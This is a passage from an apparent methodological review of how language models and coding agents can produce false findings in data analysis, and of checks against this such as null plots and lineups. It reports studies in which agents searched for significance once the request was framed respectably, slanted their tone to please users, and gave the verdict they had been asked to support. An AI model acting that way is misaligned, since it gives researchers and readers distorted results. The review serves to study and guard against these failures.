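Allen and Peterson also conclude that accuracy and resistance to pressure trade off, because the models that were most accurate with the neutral request tended to shift the most. Their measure of resistance makes this conclusion doubtful. For each department, they compute (*N* − *P*) / *N*, where *N* is the average estimate with the neutral request and *P* is the average estimate with the request to show no increase. If *N* is 8% and *P* is 2%, the estimate has fallen by 75%. But a model that misses the effect and reports zero both times gets a perfect score for resistance. The measure also includes the three departments with no real effect,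 where *N* should be close to zero and dividing by it can produce very large values.

### Demands for significance

Asher and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents respond when a researcher pushes for a significant result. In 640 sessions, two agents reanalyzed data from four political science papers that had found little or no effect. The experiment combined two framings of the research with four nudges of increasing strength.

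According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents' estimates remained stable under ordinary requests and even when the prompt explicitly asked for significant results. The agents refused that request as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented a search through many analyses as a way of reporting uncertainty, they stopped refusing and searched systematically. This inflated their estimates, more so where the study design left more choices open.

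An agent can't refuse every request for the full range of defensible results, because reporting that range is good practice. The harm arises when the researcher publishes only the largest estimate. Refusals therefore protect against a researcher who openly asks for misconduct, but much less against one who describes the same search in respectable terms, perhaps sincerely.

A request can demand a strong result without mentioning significance. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol for "one compelling, defensible finding" in simulated data with no real effects, and the models reported significant results more than half the time. Both the wording and repeated searching, which the next section covers, contributed to this.

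### Wrong facts and slanted tone

Balani and Panda distinguished two ways a suggestive request can change a model's answer. In a factual shift, the model draws the wrong conclusion from the data. In a tonal shift, the conclusion is right but the language is more positive or negative than the data justify.

The researchers wrote one summary of results for each of four situations and combined each summary with four requests. One request was neutral. In the others, they told the model to be completely honest, to search persistently for any sign of significance, or to be as brutally critical as possible. The model answered each combination 30 times, giving 480 responses, and a judge model compared these with the correct interpretation. Each cell of the table shows the share of responses with a factual shift, followed by the share with a tonal shift.

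| Data | Neutral | Honesty | Seek significance | Brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 3% / 47% | 97% / 100% |
| Difference explained by response length | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 13% | 0% / 83% |
| No effect, ample data | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 0% / 90% | 7% / 100% |
| No clear effect, too little data | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 100% / 97% | 70% / 100% |

Asking for brutal criticism led the model to dismiss a real effect in 29 of 30 responses. Its objections were that the sample was small or the results suspiciously uniform, although the effect was consistent and highly significant. It did not invent numbers. Researchers sometimes ask for harsh criticism to guard against flattery, but such a request also steers the model toward a particular conclusion.

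In the search for significance, where the figure was 100%, most responses correctly declined to claim an effect but wrongly called the result a credible null. With only 24 observations, the study could not distinguish a missing effect from one it had failed to detect. The model therefore erred in the opposite direction from the one the user wanted. In the whole experiment, the judge found only five responses that made a result look better than it was.

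Neither kind of pressure produced a factual shift when response length explained the difference. Balani and Panda conclude that a confounder, another variable that accounts for an apparent effect, protects against suggestion. A simpler explanation is that the summary marked the effect as failing the check for response length in every group of tasks, so the model only had to repeat this.

The factual and tonal categories also overlap more than they should. A tonal shift by definition requires a correct conclusion, yet nearly every response about the real effect under brutal criticism was flagged as both. The tonal figures are easiest to interpret where there are no factual shifts. For example, when there was ample data and no effect, asking the model to look for significance slanted the tone of 90% of the responses but changed none of their conclusions. A reader who skims such responses could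 still get the wrong impression. It is uncertain how often these shifts would occur with other data, because all 30 responses in a cell are about the same summary.

### When a hint is true

A hint that happens to be correct can also improve the results. The benchmark in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* covers 54 papers. Most of its tasks require an agent to rerun an analysis, but some lack the necessary data or code, and the agent should report that it can't reproduce the result. Without a suggestive prompt, Claude Code got 93% of the tasks right and Codex, running the older GPT-5.3, got 62%.

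The blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports that a confirmatory prompt raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible tasks from 62% to 74%, but lowered the share of irreproducible tasks it recognized from 90% to 60%. These figures are second-hand, but we would expect this pattern if the prompt made Codex more inclined to conclude that a result holds up. At these rates, the prompt would reduce overall accuracy if more than about 29% of the tasks were irreproducible. A user who is testing whether results reproduce can't know in advance whether the share is that high.

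A reasonable objection to neutral wording is that a hypothesis directs attention to something worth checking, much as Felin and colleagues argued about the gorilla dataset. A model asked only to "describe these 144 plots" may write 144 vague descriptions and never estimate how much weight falls on the previous token. The researcher may also know something useful, for example that earlier work found previous-token heads in this part of the network.

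The experiments suggest that posing a hypothesis as a question does little to distort the conclusion. In the immigration task, the neutral request named a hypothesis, and the agents found support for it in only 2 or 3 of 20 runs, a rate close to that of the human teams (8 of 72). However, none of these experiments compared naming a hypothesis with naming none, and the mention of the earlier null result may have kept the agents' rate low.

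When asked a specific question, the model may leave out whatever falls outside it, as GPT-4o did in Shin's tests with radiology descriptions. A researcher can get the benefits of both open and specific questions by asking them in separate sessions. Asking both in the same session is less useful because the first question and its answer remain in the context when the model answers the second.

### Advice on wording

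The most common advice is to ask instead of tell. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* by writing yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turning each into statements with the same content. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when answering the questions. Their responses to statements scored 24 points higher on the judge models' sycophancy scale. Responses became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain, from a plain statement to "I believe" to "I am convinced". They were also more sycophantic when the belief was in the first person than when it was attributed to "the user".

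AISI then found that telling the model not to be sycophantic helped much less than having it turn the user's statement into a question before answering. Having a separate model do the rewriting worked best, perhaps because the answering model's input then didn't show how committed the user was. For the attention plots, the rewriter would turn "I think layer 4 specializes in the previous token" into "Does layer 4 specialize in the previous token?"

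AISI tested topics without a clearly correct answer, where a model has little to base its answer on except the user's opinion. In data analysis, the model can check that opinion against the data, which may be why beliefs had so little effect on the analyses described above. Asking a question instead of stating an opinion probably helps less there, but it takes no extra effort.

Appeals to honesty look weaker in data analysis too. In Balani and Panda's experiment, demanding complete honesty produced no fewer factual shifts than the neutral request. When there was too little data, it produced four shifts in 30 responses instead of one, though the difference may be due to chance. Those answers also contained far fewer hedging words, even though hedging would have been appropriate. In the immigration task, the standing instruction not to tune results didn't stop Claude Code from giving the verdict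 it had been asked to support. Removing a hint is more effective than telling the model to ignore it.

Hints can also come from outside the request, and rewording the request doesn't remove them. An agent that explores a folder may find a draft abstract, a file named "layer4_previous_token_final", or comments in the code that state the expected result.

Allen and Peterson recommend making the same request in confirming, disconfirming and neutral forms and comparing the answers. If the conclusion changes while the data stay the same, the wording is affecting it. If all three answers agree, the wording is probably not affecting the conclusion, but the answers may still share a misreading of the data.

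A researcher who tries several wordings can also keep the one that gives the preferred answer. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, call this PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". The bias comes from choosing among the answers, so it can arise even when every wording is neutral. Kosch and Feger recommend registering prompts before the analysis and documenting every later change. Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

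In an opinion paper without experiments, Kosch and Feger advise against using language models for most data analysis. They argue that the output depends too much on the prompt's wording for anyone to reproduce it. This objection is strong when a model reads data as text and writes down its impressions, but weaker when an agent writes code, because others can rerun the code whatever the prompt was. They still can't reproduce how the agent got from the estimates to its conclusion unless it also wrote down a rule for that step.

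### Suggestion and plots

The data-analysis experiments in this section gave the models data files or written summaries of results, so they don't test whether a suggestive request changes how a model reads a plot. Two image experiments from earlier sections come closer to testing this, but neither isolates the effect of the wording. Vo and colleagues asked leading questions, such as whether a five-legged puma had four legs, and the models usually answered incorrectly, but the incorrect answers also matched the models' prior knowledge. Shin's request to mention anything artificial in chest images produced false alarms, but it also invited a longer answer with more room for errors.

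The researcher could use the 144 plots to test the effect of wording directly, by showing a model shuffled grids, which contain no real previous-token heads, and using each of the five requests in a fresh session. About 130 grids per request would usually be enough to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 8% to 20%.

For each grid, the model should record which diagonal is brightest and by how much before deciding whether the head counts as a previous-token head. A suggestive request that changes the recorded brightness has affected how the model reads the grids, while one that changes only the decisions has lowered the model's threshold. On the real plots, a lower threshold alone could raise the number of previous-token heads a model reports from six to sixty, even if it read every plot correctly.

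## False patterns found by searching

Even when a request doesn't hint at an answer, a language model can find patterns that aren't there. If it looks at enough plots, subgroups or statistical models, something will stand out by chance. If it then reports only that result, it presents a false pattern, even if it describes the result accurately.

### Twenty looks at nothing

Suppose a model tests for 20 relationships in data where none exist, and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a finding. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false finding is about 64%.

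Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0025, and the chance of any false finding falls to just under 5%. The stricter threshold also makes weak real effects harder to detect, and the correction only works if someone knows how many tests there were.

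In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake in BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. Some measures of activity across the network's layers correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive or negative. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these weak correlations, but not the high-scoring features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks, because those features come from real regularities in the input.

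### Eight real patterns in 27 reports

Even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false reports if real patterns are rare. Suppose 10 of 200 plots contain a real pattern. If the model flags 80% of these and 10% of the other 190, it produces 8 true reports and 19 false ones. It has classified 179 of the 200 plots correctly, or about 90%, but only 8 of its 27 reports are true.

The table shows what happens to the reports if one number changes.

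| Change | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| The model catches every real pattern | 10 | 19 | 34% |
| The model wrongly flags 1% instead of 10% | 8 | 2 | 81% |
| 100 of the 200 plots contain a real pattern | 80 | 10 | 89% |

When real patterns are rare, reducing a model's false alarms helps much more than increasing the number of real patterns it finds. The last row shows why a model can seem reliable on hand-picked, interesting plots but do badly on a whole folder.

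### Choosing an analysis after seeing the results

An agent usually chooses each analysis after seeing the result of the last one, rather than running a fixed list of tests. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many false findings this produces. The study used real databases, such as Formula 1 results and beer reviews, and randomly assigned each driver or reviewer to a treatment or control group. The treatment did nothing, so every significant effect was false.

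Eleven models each analyzed 240 of these experiments in ten rounds. In each round, the model chose which facts about the past to adjust for, such as how many beers a reviewer had rated in the previous 90 days. Such adjustments reduce noise, and they can't create an effect if the analyst chooses them without seeing the results. But the models saw the estimate and p-value from every version they tried.

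In one setup, the model had all the data from the start and chose which version to report. In the other, the data arrived in ten batches, and the model had to commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's results. He and colleagues also recorded how often the model's first analysis, written before it had seen any results, gave a significant result.

| Procedure | False findings, range across models | All models together |
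|---|---|---|
| Search on the complete data | 9.6–12.5% | 11.1% |
| Fix each analysis before its batch arrives | 5.4–7.9% | 6.8% |
| First analysis only, no search | not listed here | 7.5% |

Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false finding 40% of the time. The actual rate is much lower because all ten versions used the same people and the same random assignment, so their results were similar. Searching made false findings only about 50% more common than in the first analysis, which already had a rate of 7.5%. He and colleagues say that searching doubles the rate, but they are comparing it with the expected 5%.

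The request wasn't entirely neutral, because it mentioned that the product team believed the treatment worked. This may have encouraged the models to look for a version with a significant result, but it can't by itself explain the difference between the two setups, because both included the same sentence.

In a further test, He and colleagues took the analyses that the models had written for the batches, ran all of them on the complete data, and reported the most significant one. The false findings returned, at 8.8–12.1%. This shows that working in batches had helped because the models had to choose an analysis before seeing its effect on the data they were reporting, not because it made them write safer analyses.

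Suppose that, by chance, the treatment group contains more people who were about to become very active. A model with the complete data can find which adjustments make this chance difference look like an effect, and report one of those. A model that works in batches may also choose an adjustment that exaggerated the difference in earlier batches. But the random assignment in the next batch is independent of the earlier ones, so chance errors in that batch are as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. The model also can't change how it analyzed the earlier batches.

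The procedure amounts to a small preregistration for each batch, and it uses all the data. The usual alternative is to search one part of the data and test on the rest. In experiments with a real effect, He and colleagues found that setting aside three of the ten batches for the search made the margin of error 2–7% wider than it was with no adjustment. A refined version of the batch procedure made it 13–17% narrower.

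### How much evidence an agent requires

In that study, a fixed formula determined whether an effect was significant, but often the agent makes that decision as well. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, treated the agent's verdict as a statistical test and measured its error rates.

Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight unnamed series that might predict them. It had to build a forecasting model that it believed would beat the historical average, or conclude that none would. It could make up to 40 calls to run code and evaluate models. In 110 of the datasets, nothing predicted the returns.

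For comparison, Liu tested the eight series and the average recent return with ordinary regressions and a Holm correction, which sorts the nine p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. The corrected test produced a false positive in 8% of the 110 datasets. GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly reported that its model would beat the average in 16% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34%, the open model Qwen3-32B in 35%, and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%.

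The agents seem to have allowed for multiple testing, but not enough. In a subset of 80 datasets without a predictor, the best of the eight series had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 in 51% of datasets, so an analyst who believed every such result would have been wrong about half the time. The agents were wrong in 16–42% of these datasets. The 51% was high by chance, since the figure in a much larger simulation was 39%. This may be why even the corrected test had a false positive rate above 5%.

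In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) describe how such errors arise. They ran Codex on 11 datasets and on shuffled copies of them. The agents sometimes read too much into estimates that weren't significant, or relied on whichever test gave the most favorable result.

When one series did weakly predict the returns, Terra detected it in 84% of datasets, Opus in 74% and Sol in 57%, compared with 56% for the corrected test. Any test detects more if it accepts weaker evidence, so Liu loosened the test until it made as many false reports as each agent, then compared detection again. The three commercial agents were 3 to 10 percentage points worse than the test by one method of matching, and between 1 point worse and 11 points better by another. All of these differences could be due to chance. Qwen was clearly worse than the test by both methods.

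The design favors the test because the only real predictor had a simple linear effect, which the test checks directly. An agent might do better on more complicated patterns.

Liu then added one sentence to the request, instructing the agent to report a winning model only if it would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for everything it had tried. The table shows the effect. Sol and Terra repeated the runs without the rule for this comparison, so their figures differ slightly from those above.

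| Agent | False reports: no rule | False reports: 5% rule | Predictor detected: no rule | Predictor detected: 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Opus lost roughly as many detections as any equally strict test would. Sol and Terra became much stricter than the rule required. A corrected test with a false-positive rate of 1% would still detect about 25% of the predictors, more than Sol or Terra did.

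Whether the rule is worth using depends on how rare real patterns are. In 200 datasets with 10 real predictors in total, Opus without the rule would make about 7 true reports and 65 false ones. With the rule, it would make 4 or 5 true reports and 5 or 6 false ones, few enough for a researcher to follow up. Sol would make almost no false reports, but would usually find at most one of the 10 predictors.

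Running the same agent again is a weak safeguard. Opus reached the same verdict in all three runs on 80% of a set of 20 datasets without a predictor. If its errors were independent from run to run, at its overall error rate of 34%, all three runs would agree only about a third of the time. The agents' confidence was also a poor guide. When the commercial agents predicted that their model would win, they gave it an average chance of 59–69%, but it won only 35–48% of the time on data they hadn't seen.

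### Same data, different answers

Most questions allow several reasonable analyses, so an agent can search among valid methods without making an error in any of them. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a large stock fund. One of the study's six questions was how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be right because the share price rose over the period. The choice between dollars and shares accounts for 95% of the variation in the agents' answers.

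Both answers describe real patterns. But a researcher who has seen both can pick the one that suits their argument, and if the report states only that "volume rose", readers won't know there was a choice.

Agreement among agents can be just as misleading. When Gao and Xiao repeated the experiment with Codex, 34 of 35 agents counted shares, so a researcher who used only Codex would have seen near-unanimous evidence that volume had fallen. Methods also differed between Claude models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one kind of statistic, while every Opus agent used another.

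The disagreement hardly changed when AI reviewers criticized the reports. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports, and many switched methods. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. The agents were apparently copying the examples without working out which measure suited the question.

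When Bertran and colleagues told agents exactly what to estimate, the agents still disagreed about whether people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views. Even among analyses that passed the audit, some estimates were positive and others negative, depending on choices such as which other variables to include and which survey years to combine. A fuller description of the method can reduce this disagreement. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study, the estimates clustered around that team's result.

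An agent that searches among valid analyses can also report a result that fits its beliefs. In the immigration task in the previous section, telling agents what they believed hardly changed their estimates. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got a different result on the same topic when each agent had to fit 100 statistical models, ten at a time, and choose one to report. Half the agents were told that they held anti-immigration views and the other half that they held pro-immigration views. All were told to analyze the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result.

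After the first ten models, the pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents had nearly identical estimates. The gap between them grew with each round, and grew again when the agents chose which results to report. One anti-immigration agent took an early negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent saw almost the same estimate, attributed it to differences between countries, and adjusted for them. The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to support for welfare, the agents still disagreed, but the gap was less than half as large.

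This was barely visible in the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports across four topics, and when human experts checked a sample, a majority approved 78% of the reports in it. They saw one analysis but not the other 99, so they could judge whether it was reasonable but couldn't tell why the agent had chosen it.

Miao and colleagues propose an m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run many analyses and record all of them. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the results reported by human teams were among the most extreme 5% of plausible results. This suggests that some teams selected their results, but the agents may also have missed reasonable methods. In the trading study, none of the 150 agents used an approach that 58% of human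 teams had chosen.

An analysis in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents could therefore produce publishable claims faster than other scientists can check them.

### When the labels are wrong

Language models can also cause false findings before the statistical analysis begins. Researchers often have a model label thousands of texts, for example as economically left-wing or right-wing, and then compare the labels between groups. Errors in the labels can make this comparison wrong, even if it is a single test planned in advance.

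Suppose half the sentences in each of two parties' manifestos are right-wing, and a language model labels all of these correctly. It also mislabels as right-wing 10% of the other sentences from the first party and 2% of those from the second, perhaps because the first party writes more about taxes. The labels show 55% right-wing sentences for the first party and 51% for the second. With 5,000 sentences from each party, this false difference has a p-value below 0.001, although 97% of the labels are correct. Collecting more text makes the false result look even more certain.

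If the model mislabels items at the same rate in both groups, the errors tend to make real differences look smaller. For example, if it flips 10% of all labels at random, a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8, and a study may miss it.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often labeling errors change a conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science research. They then checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions as human labels in 2,361 comparisons between groups.

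Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, produced a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where human labels showed none. They also missed 32% of the significant differences found with human labels and reversed the direction of another 4%. Averaging the error rates for the two kinds of comparison, 26% and 36%, gives an overall risk of 31%. Random labels produced false differences only 8% of the time, so random noise can't explain GPT-4o's false findings. Its errors must often have differed between the groups being compared, as in the manifesto example.

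Highly accurate labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. In one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Careful prompting made little difference.

These rates probably overstate how often a model invents a difference or misses a large one. Baumann and colleagues treated the human result as the truth, so a p-value of 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with the model's labels counts as a false finding. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they also occurred far from it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may label more accurately.

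Labeling also gives researchers another set of choices to search through. By picking among the 18 models and a few prompts, a researcher could have produced a significant difference in 94% of the comparisons where human labels showed none. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

Even a small number of human labels helps protect against this. Using 100 human labels and no model labels, Baumann and colleagues found false differences about 10% of the time. Adding the model's labels for the remaining texts raised the rate to 30–40%, because the larger sample included the model's errors. Statistical methods that use the human labels to correct the model's labels can bring false findings down to the usual 5%, but in these tests they increased the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

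## Checks before trusting a reported pattern

A reported pattern can be false because the model misread the plot, relied on the labels, followed a hint in the request, or kept searching until something stood out. No single check catches all of these errors.

| Check | Error it can rule out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the labels | The model reported what the names suggest | It may misread the plot under any name |
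| Mix in null plots | The model sees this pattern everywhere | The null plots may differ from the real ones in other ways |
| Mix in planted patterns | The model overlooks patterns of this kind | Real patterns may be messier than planted ones |
| Calculate the claimed quantity | The model misread the plot | The quantity may not match the claim |
| Repeat on fresh data | The pattern was a fluke of the search | A bug in the recording or plotting code will recur |
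| Change the supposed cause | Two things merely occur together | The change may have side effects |

### Hidden labels and missing images

If a model gives different answers about the same plot when it is labeled "layer 4, head 11" and when it is labeled "Q7", the label is influencing the answer. Checking this takes one extra request per plot. The researcher can reveal the real names after the model has described the plot. Replacing names with codes doesn't disguise data that the model might recognize by its shape.

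A model may describe a plot it never received. The technology news site The Decoder reports that researchers asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. A failed upload in a batch of 144 requests could therefore produce a normal-looking answer.

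A researcher can test how much of an answer comes from the image by repeating the question with a different image. *To See or To Please* (2026) compares answers for the original image with answers for a black rectangle, random noise and an unrelated picture. If a model reports a bright diagonal in a black rectangle, the answer is a guess based on the question.

Trick questions test the same weakness when the image is present. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) uses three kinds: questions about a plausible chart element that isn't there, questions that assume a value 20–30% off the real one, and questions the chart can't answer. A researcher with an attention plot that has a single diagonal could ask the model how bright the second diagonal is.

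### Fifteen of 20, and nine of 20

Null plots, which contain no real pattern, show how often a model reports one anyway. In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed the same test for human analysts and called it the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. An administrator shows the analyst a series of null plots and counts the "discoveries". The analyst should believe that the real plot may be among them, because people who know that every plot is noise become complacent.

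Without practice at reading plots of random data, people can easily see patterns that aren't there. In *Graphical inference for infovis*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) show nine histograms of test accuracy, all simulated from the same flat distribution. They point out how easily a reader can find a story in them, such as a peak around 70% in one task.

Language models may see false patterns more often than people do, though the evidence is debatable. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) described two communities of animals to nine models and 100 people. One community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the other had the same proportions, with 9 and 4. When asked to pick a teammate, most models chose the larger community significantly more than half the time, and more often than people did. Mai and colleagues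 count this as seeing a connection that isn't there. But adding one good and one bad deed to each community's count, to allow for small samples, gives estimates of 68% good deeds for the larger community and 67% for the smaller, so preferring the larger one is defensible. Researchers learn more by measuring a model's false-positive rate on plots like their own.

Suppose a model flags 15 of 20 real attention plots as previous-token heads. That is weaker evidence of a pattern if the same model also flags 9 of 20 shuffled plots. If its 24 flags were spread at random over the 40 plots, 15 or more would land on real ones 5.3% of the time. The flag rate is 30 percentage points higher for real plots (75% against 45%), but with so few plots the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 54 points.

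When real patterns are rare, a flag on any single head is even less reliable. If one head in ten is a previous-token head, and the model flags all of those but also 45% of the others, only about 20% of its flags are right. Doubling the number of plots at the same rates would make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap between those rates (p of about 0.01), but still only about 20% of the flags would be right.

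These figures are reliable only if the shuffled plots match the real ones in everything except the pattern. Shuffling every weight in a row breaks this condition. Many heads in GPT-2 put most of their weight on the first token of the text, which makes the first column of the grid bright, and full shuffling destroys that column along with any diagonal. The model could then learn to label the neater-looking plots as previous-token heads. Leaving the first column in place and shuffling the rest of each row gives a fairer comparison.

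Planted patterns measure the opposite error, missing a pattern that is present. Wickham and colleagues mention that airport scanners randomly insert pictures of bags with guns or knives, which keeps the staff alert. A researcher can similarly plant lines of several brightness levels in attention plots. If the model finds every bright line but few faint ones, its answer "no pattern" rules out only bright lines. Planted lines are also tidier than real ones, so the model's success rate on them is probably an upper limit on its success rate with real lines.

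### The lineup

Buja and colleagues also turned null plots into a formal test, which they named after the police lineup. Software makes 19 null plots and puts the real plot among them in a random position. A viewer who has never seen the real plot picks the plot that looks most different from the rest. If that is the real plot, the p-value is 0.05.

If the real data contain no pattern, they come from the same random process as the null data. Since the 20 plots are also shown in random order, the one the viewer finds most striking is equally likely to be any of them. The viewer therefore picks the real plot with a probability of 1/20, and the error rate for a lineup of *m* plots is 1/*m*.

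This argument works for any feature, so nobody has to say in advance what to look for, which is a major advantage over ordinary tests. If an analyst notices two clusters in a plot and then tests the same data for two clusters, the p-value is meaningless because the analyst chose the test after seeing the clusters. In a lineup, the viewer can respond to clusters, curves or gaps, but has the same chance to notice them in the null plots.

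The researcher still has to choose beforehand how to generate the null plots, as *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) stresses, and that choice determines what a correct pick means. If the null plots are fully shuffled attention grids, a viewer might pick the real grid because its first column is bright, which shows only that the weights aren't in random order. Asking the viewer to explain the pick reveals this, and *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) points out that classical tests don't provide this information. A wrong pick doesn't show that the data contain no pattern.

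A human viewer can take the test only once per dataset, since anyone who has seen the real plot may recognize it. A language model can take it again in a new session, because nothing carries over from the last one. This doesn't work if the plot shows a famous dataset that was in the model's training data.

### More viewers, more lineups

When several viewers each try to pick the real plot from the same 20, Buja and colleagues calculate the probability that at least as many would pick it by chance. (The inequality in their formula is reversed.) If two of three viewers pick it, the p-value is about 0.007. This calculation is valid only if viewers choose independently, but people who look at the same 20 plots tend to be drawn to the same ones. If 11 of 73 viewers pick the real plot, the formula gives a p-value of about 0.001, but the evidence is weaker than that if one accidental feature drew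 most of those 11 to it.

If a language model always picks the same plot from a 20-plot lineup, ten runs count as only one viewer, and the p-value for picking the real plot stays at 0.05. Repeating the test with new null plots helps, but less than a second independent test would. A model that picks the real plot from two lineups, each with 19 new null plots, has in effect ranked it above 38 null plots. If the data contain no real pattern, the chance of that is 1/39, compared with 1/400 for two independent tests.

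No published study seems to have given a lineup to a general vision-language model. The closest is *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024), which uses a network trained for one kind of plot. The network estimates how far a plot departs from what a well-fitting statistical model would produce. It can give a positive number even for a null plot, so the paper compares the real plot's number with those of 19 null plots and reports a departure only if the real one is highest. The paper recommends at least 100 null plots for a stable threshold. The same method should work with a vision-language model that scores each plot from 0 to 100. Scoring each plot in a separate request avoids the problems these models have with many images at once.

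A lineup for each of the 144 heads would be a poor way to look for previous-token heads. To keep the chance of any false finding at 5%, each lineup would need 2,880 plots. A script can compare a head's weight on the previous token with 2,879 shuffled versions in seconds. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups* (2014) says that nobody would use a lineup in practice when a conventional test is available. Lineups are for questions that no formula can answer, such as whether anything about a plot is unusual.

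The free R package nullabor keeps track of which plot in a lineup is real. University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Model Assumptions with Lineup Plots* explains how to use it. The package prints the real plot's position as a coded message, which the user decodes after choosing a plot. An agent that can run R could decode the message too, so it should receive only the finished picture.

### The 144 plots from start to finish

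The researcher first writes down the rule that a head counts as a previous-token head if the previous token gets the largest weight at 90% or more of the positions, leaving out the first few tokens of each passage. The researcher also plans to discard the model's readings if the model flags more than 5 of 100 shuffled plots or misses more than 2 of 20 bright planted lines.

Setting pass criteria before seeing the results makes failures visible. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), a study of when vision-language models trust an image, lists its criteria next to the outcomes. One criterion required counts from large text collections to correlate with the models' prior expectations at 0.3 or more. The correlations were between 0.07 and 0.18, so the paper marks the test as failed. Without the criterion, a reader might have taken these weak positive correlations as support.

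Next, the researcher adds controls to the 144 real plots. These are 100 shuffled plots, 60 with planted lines (20 bright, 20 medium and 20 faint), and 20 near misses with a line two tokens back. The researcher labels all 324 plots with random codes and sends them to the model in random order, one per request, with the same neutral form to fill in. At the image size and price used earlier for Claude Fable 5, the images and instructions cost about $13. The researcher saves the answers before decoding the labels.

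Suppose the model flags 3 shuffled plots, 1 near miss, all 20 bright lines, 16 medium ones and 5 faint ones, so its readings pass. If it then flags 25 real plots, three or four of those flags are probably false, because about 120 real plots have no such line and the model flags 3% of plots without one. It may also have missed many heads with a faint line.

The researcher then calculates, for every head, how often the previous token gets the largest weight. Checking only the 25 flagged heads would not reveal any that the model missed. When the model's reading and the calculation disagree, the researcher looks at the plot. The model may have misread it, or the rule may be wrong, for example if a head attends to the previous token except where a word repeats.

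The calculation makes the model unnecessary for this question. But the model also points out things that nobody wrote a script to compute, such as the gap in head 11's line or two plots that look identical to the researcher reading the forms. The controls also indicate how far to trust the model on similar questions that have no formula, though its error rates may differ there.

Heads that just passed the 90% limit may have done so by luck, so the next step is to repeat the calculation on new text with the same limit. The new text should include dialogue, lists and computer code as well as ordinary prose, because a head can behave differently on different kinds of text. If a head reaches 90% on prose but drops to 60% on code, the report should describe it as a previous-token head for prose.

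All of this concerns where a head attends. Testing whether head 11 in layer 4 helps GPT-2 continue phrases it has already seen requires an intervention. The researcher replaces the head's output with its average over many passages, then measures how much the probability of the correct next word in a repeated phrase falls. Doing the same to other heads in layer 4 shows whether the drop is specific to head 11. If replacing head 11's output has no effect, the head may still help, because another head may do the same thing.

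### Second opinions

Asking the model again catches errors that vary from run to run, but strong models make fewer of those. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), models answered each law school admission question five times. When the best models were wrong, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times. On 1,037 questions, a majority vote corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers. Small models changed their answers much more often, and voting raised their accuracy by four to five percentage points.

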